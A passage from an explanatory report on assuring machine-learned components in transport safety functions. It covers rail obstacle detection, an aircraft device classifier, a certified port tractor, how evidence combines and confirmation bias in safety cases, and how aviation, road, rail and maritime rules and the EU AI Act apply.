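| Evidence | What it contributes | Gap it leaves | What can fill the gap |
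|---|---|---|---|
| Data review | Images cover the ODD and have correct labels | The model may learn a shortcut from good data | White-box evaluation and tests on new lines |
| White-box evaluation | The detector responds to the obstacle and not to its surroundings | Covers only the images and features examined | Tests over whole journeys |
| Testing | Measured miss rate on the train's own computer | Too few rare obstacles to show a very low rate | Monitor with another type of sensor |
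| Runtime monitor | The train brakes when the camera image is unfamiliar or another sensor disagrees | May miss an obstacle that the detector also misses | Lower speed, fences, a narrower ODD |
| Human oversight | Experts review the case; control-room staff authorise restarts and can suspend the service | Too slow for an obstacle just ahead | The train brakes before asking for help |

Some gaps in the evidence can be filled only by restricting the operation. If fog limits the detector's range to 150 metres, a train braking at 0.8 m/s² can stop in that distance only from about 55 km/h or less, and its speed must be lower still to allow for reaction time. The safety case then depends on a speed limit, which engineers can enforce with conventional software.

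### What the project could not show

Four concerns remained open at the end of the project:

- **Synthetic data.** Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that adequately demonstrates that the difference between synthetic and real images is harmless, and the project could not demonstrate it either.
- **Corner cases.** Developers need a way to find the rare, difficult situations in the ODD, show that the model handles them, and detect unfamiliar ones during operation.
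- **Uncertainty.** The train should recognise when it is outside its domain, when the image is ambiguous, and when the model has not learned enough. The project did not address this.
- **Data drift.** Methods exist for detecting changes in service, but the team had not applied them to the train.

These gaps are more serious together than separately, because all four concern situations that the real training images do not represent well. For example, developers have few real photographs of a tree lying across the track, so they generate synthetic ones, but they cannot show that these are realistic enough. The detector may then miss a real fallen tree, and the monitor that should flag the unfamiliar image is also unproven. Even good evidence on the 17 other concerns does not compensate for this.

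Zeller and Schnitzer publish neither detection rates nor an assessor's verdict. Based on their account, an authority could not accept the top claim for unrestricted driverless operation. It could consider a narrower claim, such as slow operation on a fenced line, or shadow mode with a driver in charge while the developers collect the missing evidence.

### ADIMA, assessed against EASA's objectives

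ADIMA, a research system from the University of Stuttgart, recognises devices plugged into an aircraft's electronics from their current and voltage. The prototype distinguishes four colours of LED. Its developers considered using it for cabin lighting at Level D and emergency lighting at Level A. Luettig and colleagues compared their work with EASA's 2024 concept paper.

One network classifies LEDs by colour. It was correct on all the training and validation data, but when the developers connected motors or left sockets empty, it still output a colour every time, mostly with 100% confidence. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs each measurement. The reconstruction error was about 0.0001 for aged LEDs and 0.1 for unknown devices, so the system can reject unknown devices before their measurements reach the first network. But the autoencoder did not detect an unfamiliar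 type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one.

Luettig and colleagues judged EASA's objectives on human factors, ethics and explainability not applicable because the system has no contact with the crew. They also excluded objectives on reusing models. Excluding all the explainability objectives goes too far, since some of them serve engineers and accident investigators. The system also fits poorly into EASA's classification. Luettig and colleagues placed it at Level 3B, which the 2024 paper does not cover.

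The project did not meet other objectives that applied. It provided no generalisation bounds, no analysis of the learning algorithm's stability and no final confirmation that the data and the ODD were appropriate. Several of these objectives apply at Level A but not at Level D. The developers also could not provide the independence required at Level A, partly because one person did both the analysis and the implementation. The experiment therefore comes much closer to a case for cabin lighting than for emergency lighting.

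Luettig and colleagues also tried the Overarching Properties, a framework developed with NASA and the FAA. The developer must argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. The framework helped them find "defeaters", specific reasons why an argument might fail. They could not show that the ODD was complete, had no way to measure when they had tested enough, and did not know whether they had found every source of unintended behaviour.

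### The Oxa port tractor

On 9 December 2026, two trade publications reported that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had certified a driverless tractor for moving trailers in ports and logistics yards. The British company Oxa developed the tractor's driving system. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that TÜV SÜD assessed how the tractor perceives its surroundings and avoids collisions, as well as its cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD used the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that TÜV SÜD examined the safety architecture, including the use of AI in safety functions and protection against corruption of the system.

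Oxa's chief executive called the certification a "world-first for Physical AI". TÜV SÜD says, more narrowly, that this is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. In July 2025, TÜV SÜD (2025) had announced its first assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept for an autonomous terminal tractor, made by the Munich company Fernride. That assessment was carried out under the older Machinery Directive and covered a concept, whereas the Oxa certification covers a specific vehicle model.

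Neither report includes the certificate, the safety case, the required reliability, the operating limits or any test results. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the tractor may work in heavy rain or among people on foot, or how much the safety case relies on the learned model rather than on conventional sensors and brakes. The certificate is evidence that an independent body accepted the argument, but outsiders cannot use these reports to check that argument or apply the same reasoning to a train.

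The setting may have made approval easier, because a tractor travelling at 25 km/h and braking at 3 m/s² stops in about eight metres, and stopping in a yard is usually safe. Oxa takes responsibility as manufacturer for the complete vehicle, but each port or warehouse still has to assess the risks at its own site. The first tractors are going to a port in Dubai, where the operator will need to check that the certified conditions match the local heat, dust and traffic.

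### Why confidence in separate evidence does not multiply

Suppose either the train's test results or the monitor trials would be enough to establish safety, and an assessor thinks each has a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that both are misleading is $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%, only if the reasons for doubting them are independent.

Both sets of results may depend on the same description of the ODD. Let $s$ be the chance that this description omits something important and so invalidates both, and $q$ the chance that either one is misleading for reasons of its own. The chance that both are misleading is then

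$$s + (1-s)\,q^2.$$

If half of each 10% doubt comes from the ODD, $s$ is 5% and $q$ is about 5.3%. The combined doubt is also about 5.3%, more than five times the original estimate. A third piece of evidence that depends on the same ODD would reduce it only to 5.0%. Halving the doubt about the ODD instead would reduce it to 2.8%, so asking experienced drivers what the ODD description leaves out could reduce the doubt more than another test campaign would.

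Multiplying the confidence in each claim can also make a safety case look too weak. Suppose a top claim needs 17 smaller claims to be true and the assessor is 95% confident in each. Multiplying gives 42%. But if the same faulty assumption would make all of them false together, confidence in the top claim could be as high as 95%. If no two of them could be false together, it is 15%. The assessor cannot choose a figure from this range without knowing what the claims have in common.

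Aviation rules let engineers combine less rigorously developed systems to reach a higher assurance level, provided the systems are independent. Luettig and colleagues question whether this works for learned components, because nobody has shown how to ensure their independence. Their own design for emergency lighting uses different hardware and separate networks, one working with fixed currents and the other with fixed voltages, but both could still give the wrong result for a green LED that behaves electrically like a blue one. Assessors should therefore list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and look for any that appear more than once, which typically involve the ODD, the labels, the simulator or the team that wrote the requirements.

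### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

People who write a safety case know what it is supposed to conclude, and often their employer cannot sell the product until an authority agrees. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this encourages confirmation bias, in which engineers look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She wants them to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

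The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the work as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

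ADIMA is a milder example of a justification that followed a result. One requirement limited false positives to 5% and false negatives to 1% when judging an LED's health. In tests, the autoencoder classed 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged ones as new. Luettig and colleagues accepted both figures, reasoning that a new LED may have a short life and that an aged one still works. The limits may have been meant for broken LEDs rather than aged ones, and the reasons for accepting the figures may be sound, but a reviewer would trust those reasons more if the developers had recorded them before the test. For data reviews, EASA similarly advises developers to decide how they will choose and check a statistical method before they use it.

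Independent assessors are the most common remedy. The safe.trAIn process requires an independent assessment before the train enters service. Independence alone is not enough, as the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser who supported it without reading the underlying reports. An assessor also needs time, access to the model and the freedom to run tests that the developer did not choose.

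A safety case for the train should also include counter-evidence, including failed tests, rejected models, near misses in shadow mode and engineers' objections to a release. If developers tested 20 versions on the same images and submitted the best, the assessor needs to know about the other 19. Before the final test, the developers should state which result would make them withdraw the claim.

Stating doubts explicitly makes the safety argument easier to challenge. For each claim, someone other than its author writes down how it could be false, and the developers answer the doubt with evidence, restrict the operation or ask the authority to accept the remaining risk. The four open concerns in safe.trAIn and the defeaters in ADIMA are useful for this reason. Such lists can also become routine paperwork if people include only doubts they can answer.

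Defenders of safety cases can reply that bias also affects developers who only follow a checklist, and that there is no established checklist yet for learned models. Paterson and colleagues say that developers using a technology without settled safety practice have to explain why their methods are sufficient. This is a good reason to require a written argument, provided the authority challenges its claims and is prepared to refuse approval.

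## What aviation, road, rail and maritime authorities require

An authority needs a legal ground to refuse approval, and in December 2026 very little binding transport law deals specifically with machine learning. Most documents that do are drafts, voluntary codes or industry standards. A standard has no legal force of its own, but it gains some when an authority accepts it. For example, no law requires developers to use DO-178C, but the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to meet their software rules. A developer who wants to use another method has to convince them that it is as good.

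| Instrument | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published March 2024; EASA can apply it to single projects |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Proposed June 2026; comments closed in August |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Target date 31 December 2026 |
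| FAA AI roadmap | Plan | Published 2024; sets no requirements |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (automated driving) | International rules | Adopted 24 June 2026; not yet in force |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | Binding law | In force |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Industry specification | Published 2024 |
| EU rail approval law | Binding law | In force; not specific to AI |
| EN 50716 (rail software) | Industry standard | Describes machine learning only in general terms |
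| IMO code for autonomous cargo ships | Voluntary code | In effect since 1 July 2026 |
| Bureau Veritas and DNV guidance | Voluntary guidance | Published |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | In force; reaches most vehicles only through other laws |

### Aviation: detailed guidance and no binding rules yet

EASA has published the most detailed material for any mode of transport, but none of it is law. EASA states that Issue 02 of its concept paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The agency can still apply the paper to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle a question that existing rules leave open. An applicant who wants approval before formal rules exist therefore has good reason to treat the paper's objectives as conditions for approval.

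EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2, where a person decides or supervises. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that it sets high-level, technology-neutral requirements and doesn't amend the existing rules for each sector. It therefore doesn't apply to any aircraft, control tower or airport by itself. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the requirements to each domain. Ryan reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal.

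Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper goes further than the draft rules by adding symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and facts), reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) and Level 3. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, so new requirements should now come mainly through rulemaking.

The industry standard ED-324 / ARP6983 is still a draft. A first ballot in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. EUROCAE has scheduled the worked use cases for mid-2027, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, so the first developers to use the standard will have to apply its objectives without those examples.

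The first issue of ED-324 covers only models trained on labelled data before release. It excludes human factors and information security, so a developer could meet every objective without finding out whether a pilot can supervise the system. EUROCAE plans a separate report on each subject. Publication won't make ED-324 binding, since EASA and the FAA would first have to recognise it, as they did with DO-178C.

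### Where the assurance-level caps differ

EASA and the committee both limit how critical a learned component may be. EASA's reasons are that it has little operational experience with its own guidance, and that nobody has yet worked out how to show compliance with several objectives at the highest levels. Air traffic control software has its own scales, the software assurance level (SWAL) and the assurance level (AL), and 1 is the strictest level on both. The table gives the strictest level each document allows.

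| | Aircraft | Air traffic systems, SWAL | Air traffic systems, AL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02, learning from labelled data | DAL C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA Issue 02, learning without labels | DAL D | 4 | 5 |
| ED-324, draft of August 2025 | DAL C | 2 | 3 |

The two documents set the same limit for aircraft but different limits for air traffic control. The committee treats DAL C, SWAL 2 and AL 3 as equivalent limits. EASA accepts DAL C for aircraft but excludes SWAL 2 and AL 3 for air traffic control, where it is therefore one level stricter. If a safety assessment assigned SWAL 2 to a tool that warns controllers about converging aircraft, EASA would reject the tool under Issue 02 even if its developer followed ED-324 in full.

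Stricter requirements on the ground are defensible because one faulty tool can mislead a controller about many aircraft at once, although the safety assessment that set the level should already have accounted for this. If EASA keeps the difference in its final rules, it will need to explain why a failure of the same severity calls for more caution in a control room.

EASA also does not let developers get around the cap by combining independent lower-level items inside an ML constituent. It promises to revisit the limits as experience grows. Until then, the emergency-lighting version of ADIMA cannot be approved under Issue 02, however strong the evidence, because that function needs Level A.

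### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA has published a plan for AI assurance but not a set of requirements. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, and that this is harder for systems that learn their behaviour. The agency's page on machine learning, *Technical Discipline*, states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Yet on 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on AI or any other subject.

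Developers therefore agree with the FAA on a means of compliance for each project, as Collins Aerospace did for its cruising-altitude network at Level D. This lets the agency approve a simple product without waiting for a general rule. But these agreements are usually confidential, so the next applicant cannot learn much from them. Research is slow to be published. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) appeared in June 2026 and reports on work that ended in September 2024. It still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

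### Roads: international rules for the whole driving system

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, in two versions. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It will enter into force for the countries that apply it unless more than a fifth of governments object by the end of January 2027. The other version, a global technical regulation, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. It does not bind manufacturers directly. A government that voted for it must put the text through its own rulemaking procedure but may then decide not to adopt it.

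Approval under the UN rules comes before in-service monitoring and is based on a safety case, tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system. The audit covers how the company finds hazards, decides on releases and corrects faults. Tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads check the claims in the safety case.

The manufacturer has to show that its tests are credible. If a simulated car stops in 30 metres on a wet road and the real one needs 36, the simulator overstates the car's braking, and its results for near-collisions in the wet are unreliable until someone corrects it. The comparison between the simulator and the real car has to cover the sensors as well as the brakes, because a simulator can reproduce a car's movements accurately and still produce camera images that are cleaner than real ones.

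These rules concern the behaviour of the whole driving system and largely leave the manufacturer to explain how it assured the network inside. The manufacturer could base its safety case on a careful review of training data or on millions of test kilometres. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, binding since 2022, has a similar structure, with an audit, tests and a check on the credibility of simulations.

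ISO/PAS 8800 fills part of the gap, and an approval authority may well ask whether a manufacturer followed it. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full ISO standard. After at most six years, ISO must convert such a specification into another type of document or withdraw it. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), published in March, is weaker still, since it describes itself as an information report "with no mandatory requirements".

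In the United States, manufacturers don't have to follow any of these documents. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and have no test for a learned driving model. Some states, such as California, also require permits. China, by contrast, has a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026.

### Rail: a strict approval route with no entry for learned software

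European rail law has no special rules for AI, so a learned obstacle detector has to pass through the ordinary procedure:

1. The manufacturer has the train checked against the EU's technical specifications for interoperability, and against any national rules that remain.
2. It analyses the risks of significant changes using a common safety method that EU law prescribes.
3. An independent assessment body examines that analysis and writes a report.
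4. The EU Agency for Railways authorises the train if it will run in several countries. For a single country, the manufacturer can apply to the national authority instead.
5. The train operator checks that the train suits the route and manages the remaining risks in service.

The second step is the difficult one. Under the common safety method, a manufacturer can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No recognised rail code covers the development of learned models. EN 50128, the predecessor of EN 50716, advised against using AI to correct faults at SIL 1 to 4. Comparison does not work either, because hardly any main-line train has a learned detector in a safety function. A manufacturer could try to compare its detector with human drivers, but railways have seldom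 measured how reliably drivers spot obstacles.

The remaining option is explicit estimation, for which the method includes numerical targets. If a technical failure could lead directly to an accident that kills many people, its rate need not be reduced below $10^{-9}$ per operating hour. For accidents that typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the figure is $10^{-7}$. Failing to detect a track worker would probably belong in the second class. Testing alone could not demonstrate a rate of $10^{-7}$ in a reasonable time, so the manufacturer would have to rely less on the detector by adding fences, lowering speeds or using a second type of sensor.

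Rail developers have had to borrow methods from elsewhere, as the safe.trAIn team did with its list of AI safety concerns. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI in safety functions for any industry but contains no rail requirements. For train control and signalling, the EU's technical specification makes some conventional safety standards compulsory, so a machine-learned component there would have to meet requirements written for hand-coded software.

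### Ships: a voluntary code and private rules

The IMO's code for autonomous ships covers only cargo ships and is voluntary for now. The IMO plans to gather experience with it, adopt a mandatory version by mid-2030 and bring that version into force no earlier than 2032. Because the current code is voluntary, it cannot override the conventions that already bind ships, which require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". If an owner wants cameras and a neural network to do part of the lookout's work, the flag state has to accept the arrangement as an equivalent or grant an exemption where the conventions allow one, and two flag states could decide differently about the same ship.

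The code deals mainly with what the ship and its crew must be able to do, including oversight by remote operators and the responsibility of the master. Classification societies supply more of the technical detail. Bureau Veritas has guidelines on machine learning. DNV, a Norwegian society, has a recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems in all industries, DNV-RP-0671, and separate class guidance for autonomous and remotely operated ships.

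Such guidance can become binding by contract. If an owner orders a ship with a class notation for autonomous functions, the shipyard has to meet the society's conditions for that notation. The owner can also choose another society with different conditions. Societies compete in this way for conventional ships too, but they share common requirements for much of the hull and machinery and don't yet have any for training data.

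### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

The EU AI Act applies across industries. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component of a regulated product that needs outside assessment. For high-risk AI, Chapter III, Section 2 requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers of lifts and medical devices will have to meet these requirements directly.

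The AI Act puts the laws on aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment in a separate list, Section B of Annex I, and applies only a few of its own articles to these products. Those articles mainly require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new rules under each sector's law. For a runway detector, the requirements pass from the AI Act to the civil aviation regulation, then to the specifications that EASA is drafting in NPA 2025-07, and finally to EASA's assessment of the applicant. Slides published by ICAO, the UN aviation agency, set EASA's guidance beside the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight.

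The Commission only has to take the requirements "into account", so it could adapt one of them or conclude that existing aviation rules already achieve the same result. Until the Commission adopts a sector rule, aircraft and train manufacturers have no new duty under the Act to review their data.

The dates changed in 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

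| Date | What applies | Relevance to transport |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Duty to take the requirements into account in aviation rules | Binds the Commission, not manufacturers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses | Direct for AI in road traffic management |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Indirect for aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment |

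An aircraft manufacturer's duties will start when the aviation rules that contain them start, which could be before or after August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* simplifies this by including aviation equipment among the products affected in that month. The first date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, which reproduces the provision on aviation, covering rules on aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, which deal with aircrew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

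Road traffic management is the exception to the indirect route. The Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic among its stand-alone high-risk uses. A neural network that controls traffic lights could therefore come under the full requirements in December 2027, while one that processes camera images in a car would not. The Act applies to trains through the EU's rail interoperability directive, which excludes metros and trams. Metros may therefore not be covered at all, although they are where driverless trains are most common.

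The Omnibus also moved machinery, such as Oxa's port tractor, into the indirect group. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Commission must now write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's high-risk requirements and its articles on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. The parallel clause for aviation mentions only the high-risk requirements, presumably because aviation law already has its own reporting system.

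As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act lets an independent assessor of a high-risk product see the trained model and its parameters if every other reasonable way of checking the product has proved insufficient. This is the closest that EU law comes to requiring access for white-box evaluation. However, the Commission does not have to extend this right to aircraft, cars, trains or ships, because the right is in the Act's rules on conformity assessment, outside the section that the Commission must take into account for those vehicles.

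### What counts as a safety component

The indirect route also depends on whether an AI system is a safety component, a term the Omnibus narrowed. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance do not qualify on that ground.

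According to White & Case, the AI Act's exemption for systems that assist users or optimise performance applies only if their failure creates no risk to health or safety. The Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes might count as performance optimisation. A driving network should remain a safety component even if its manufacturer describes its purpose as automation, because its failure can kill someone. Aviation and road authorities can regulate a system under their own laws even if the AI Act doesn't class it as high-risk.

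### Requirements in each mode

In the next table, "required" means that binding law in force demands it, and "recommended" covers guidance, voluntary codes, industry standards and drafts.

| Mode | Data review | White-box evaluation | Traceability | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Recommended | Recommended, with methods left to the developer | Required for design records; recommended for training data | Required through the pilot's or controller's role; AI-specific objectives recommended |
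| Aviation, US | Absent from general policy; settled for each project | Absent | Required for design records | Required through the pilot's role |
| Road, EU | Recommended | Recommended for high-risk functions | Required for software versions and serious incidents; recommended for training data | Required for driver assistance; varies for driverless vehicles |
| Road, US | Recommended by industry documents only | Recommended by industry documents only | Crash reports required; the rest recommended | Absent from federal vehicle standards |
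| Rail, EU | Absent | Absent | Required for hazards; absent for training data | Absent for AI; the operator's general duties apply |
| Ships | Recommended by classification societies | Absent from the IMO code | Recommended | Required through the master's role; remote-operation provisions recommended |

The entries for human oversight look stronger than they are, because most come from older laws that put a pilot or master in charge but do not address whether that person can detect a network's errors in time. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

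### Why the modes differ

Some of the differences have good technical reasons. Aviation needs stronger evidence before release because an aircraft has to keep flying, while a port tractor can stop almost anywhere. Fleet size also matters. Monitoring in service is a useful part of road approval because a robotaxi company with 3,000 cars can collect enough driving data in a few weeks to detect a rise in minor collisions. A manufacturer that builds 50 trains for one region will wait years for comparable evidence.

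Differences between institutions explain at least as much of the variation in requirements. EASA approves designs across Europe and employs specialists who can write hundreds of pages of guidance. A ship may fly the flag of a small state that leaves nearly all technical work to a classification society. American road regulators have never approved vehicles before sale, and they still don't when the vehicles use machine learning.

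Demand has also affected how quickly authorities write AI rules. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers, so road authorities had to write rules for them. Operators of driverless metros mostly keep people off the track with fences and platform doors, so the trains do not need a neural network to recognise people. Rail authorities will need AI rules only when driverless trains leave such protected lines, which may be why they have so few.

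### The case for and against common rules

The transport modes use the same technology, and often the same suppliers. A company that sells an obstacle detector for port tractors, ships and trains faces one set of rules for the tractors, another for the ships and no AI-specific rules for the trains. Common rules would let it explain once how it separates test data from training data, audits labels and controls model versions. They would also give rail a starting point. Assessors who can examine a neural network are scarce, and a small flag state or national rail authority could share them with others instead of trying to hire its own.

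In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules. They argue that the move leaves workers in legal uncertainty for two years, and that voluntary standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to detect a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

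The transfer will not delay the requirements for AI in machinery if the Commission meets its deadline of 2 August 2028 for the Machinery Regulation, because the requirements for AI in products would have started on the same date under the direct rules. This weakens the complaint about timing. But the transfer adds a step that could run late, and the EU has a poor record of meeting such deadlines. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards meant to support the Act, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

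That delay is also an argument against common rules. Standards that cover every industry take long to negotiate and tend to be general. A requirement for "sufficiently representative" data means little until someone specifies conditions such as haze on an approach path or a tree across a railway line, and people in each mode know those conditions best. Two sets of rules for one product can also conflict, which is why the EU kept vehicles on a separate list. EASA doesn't want others to copy its model unchanged, and instead proposes common questions, terms and expectations about evidence.

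Much of the disagreement disappears when the parts of an assessment that depend on the vehicle are separated from those that do not. The arithmetic of failure-free testing is the same for a ship and a car, and test data can leak into training in the same ways. A common standard could cover these, along with the format of dataset records and the conditions under which an assessor may examine the model. Permitted failure rates, operating conditions, fallbacks and the time a supervisor needs depend on the mode of transport. A common limit on assurance levels would be a mistake because a fault that halts a tractor in a yard could leave an aircraft without guidance near the ground.
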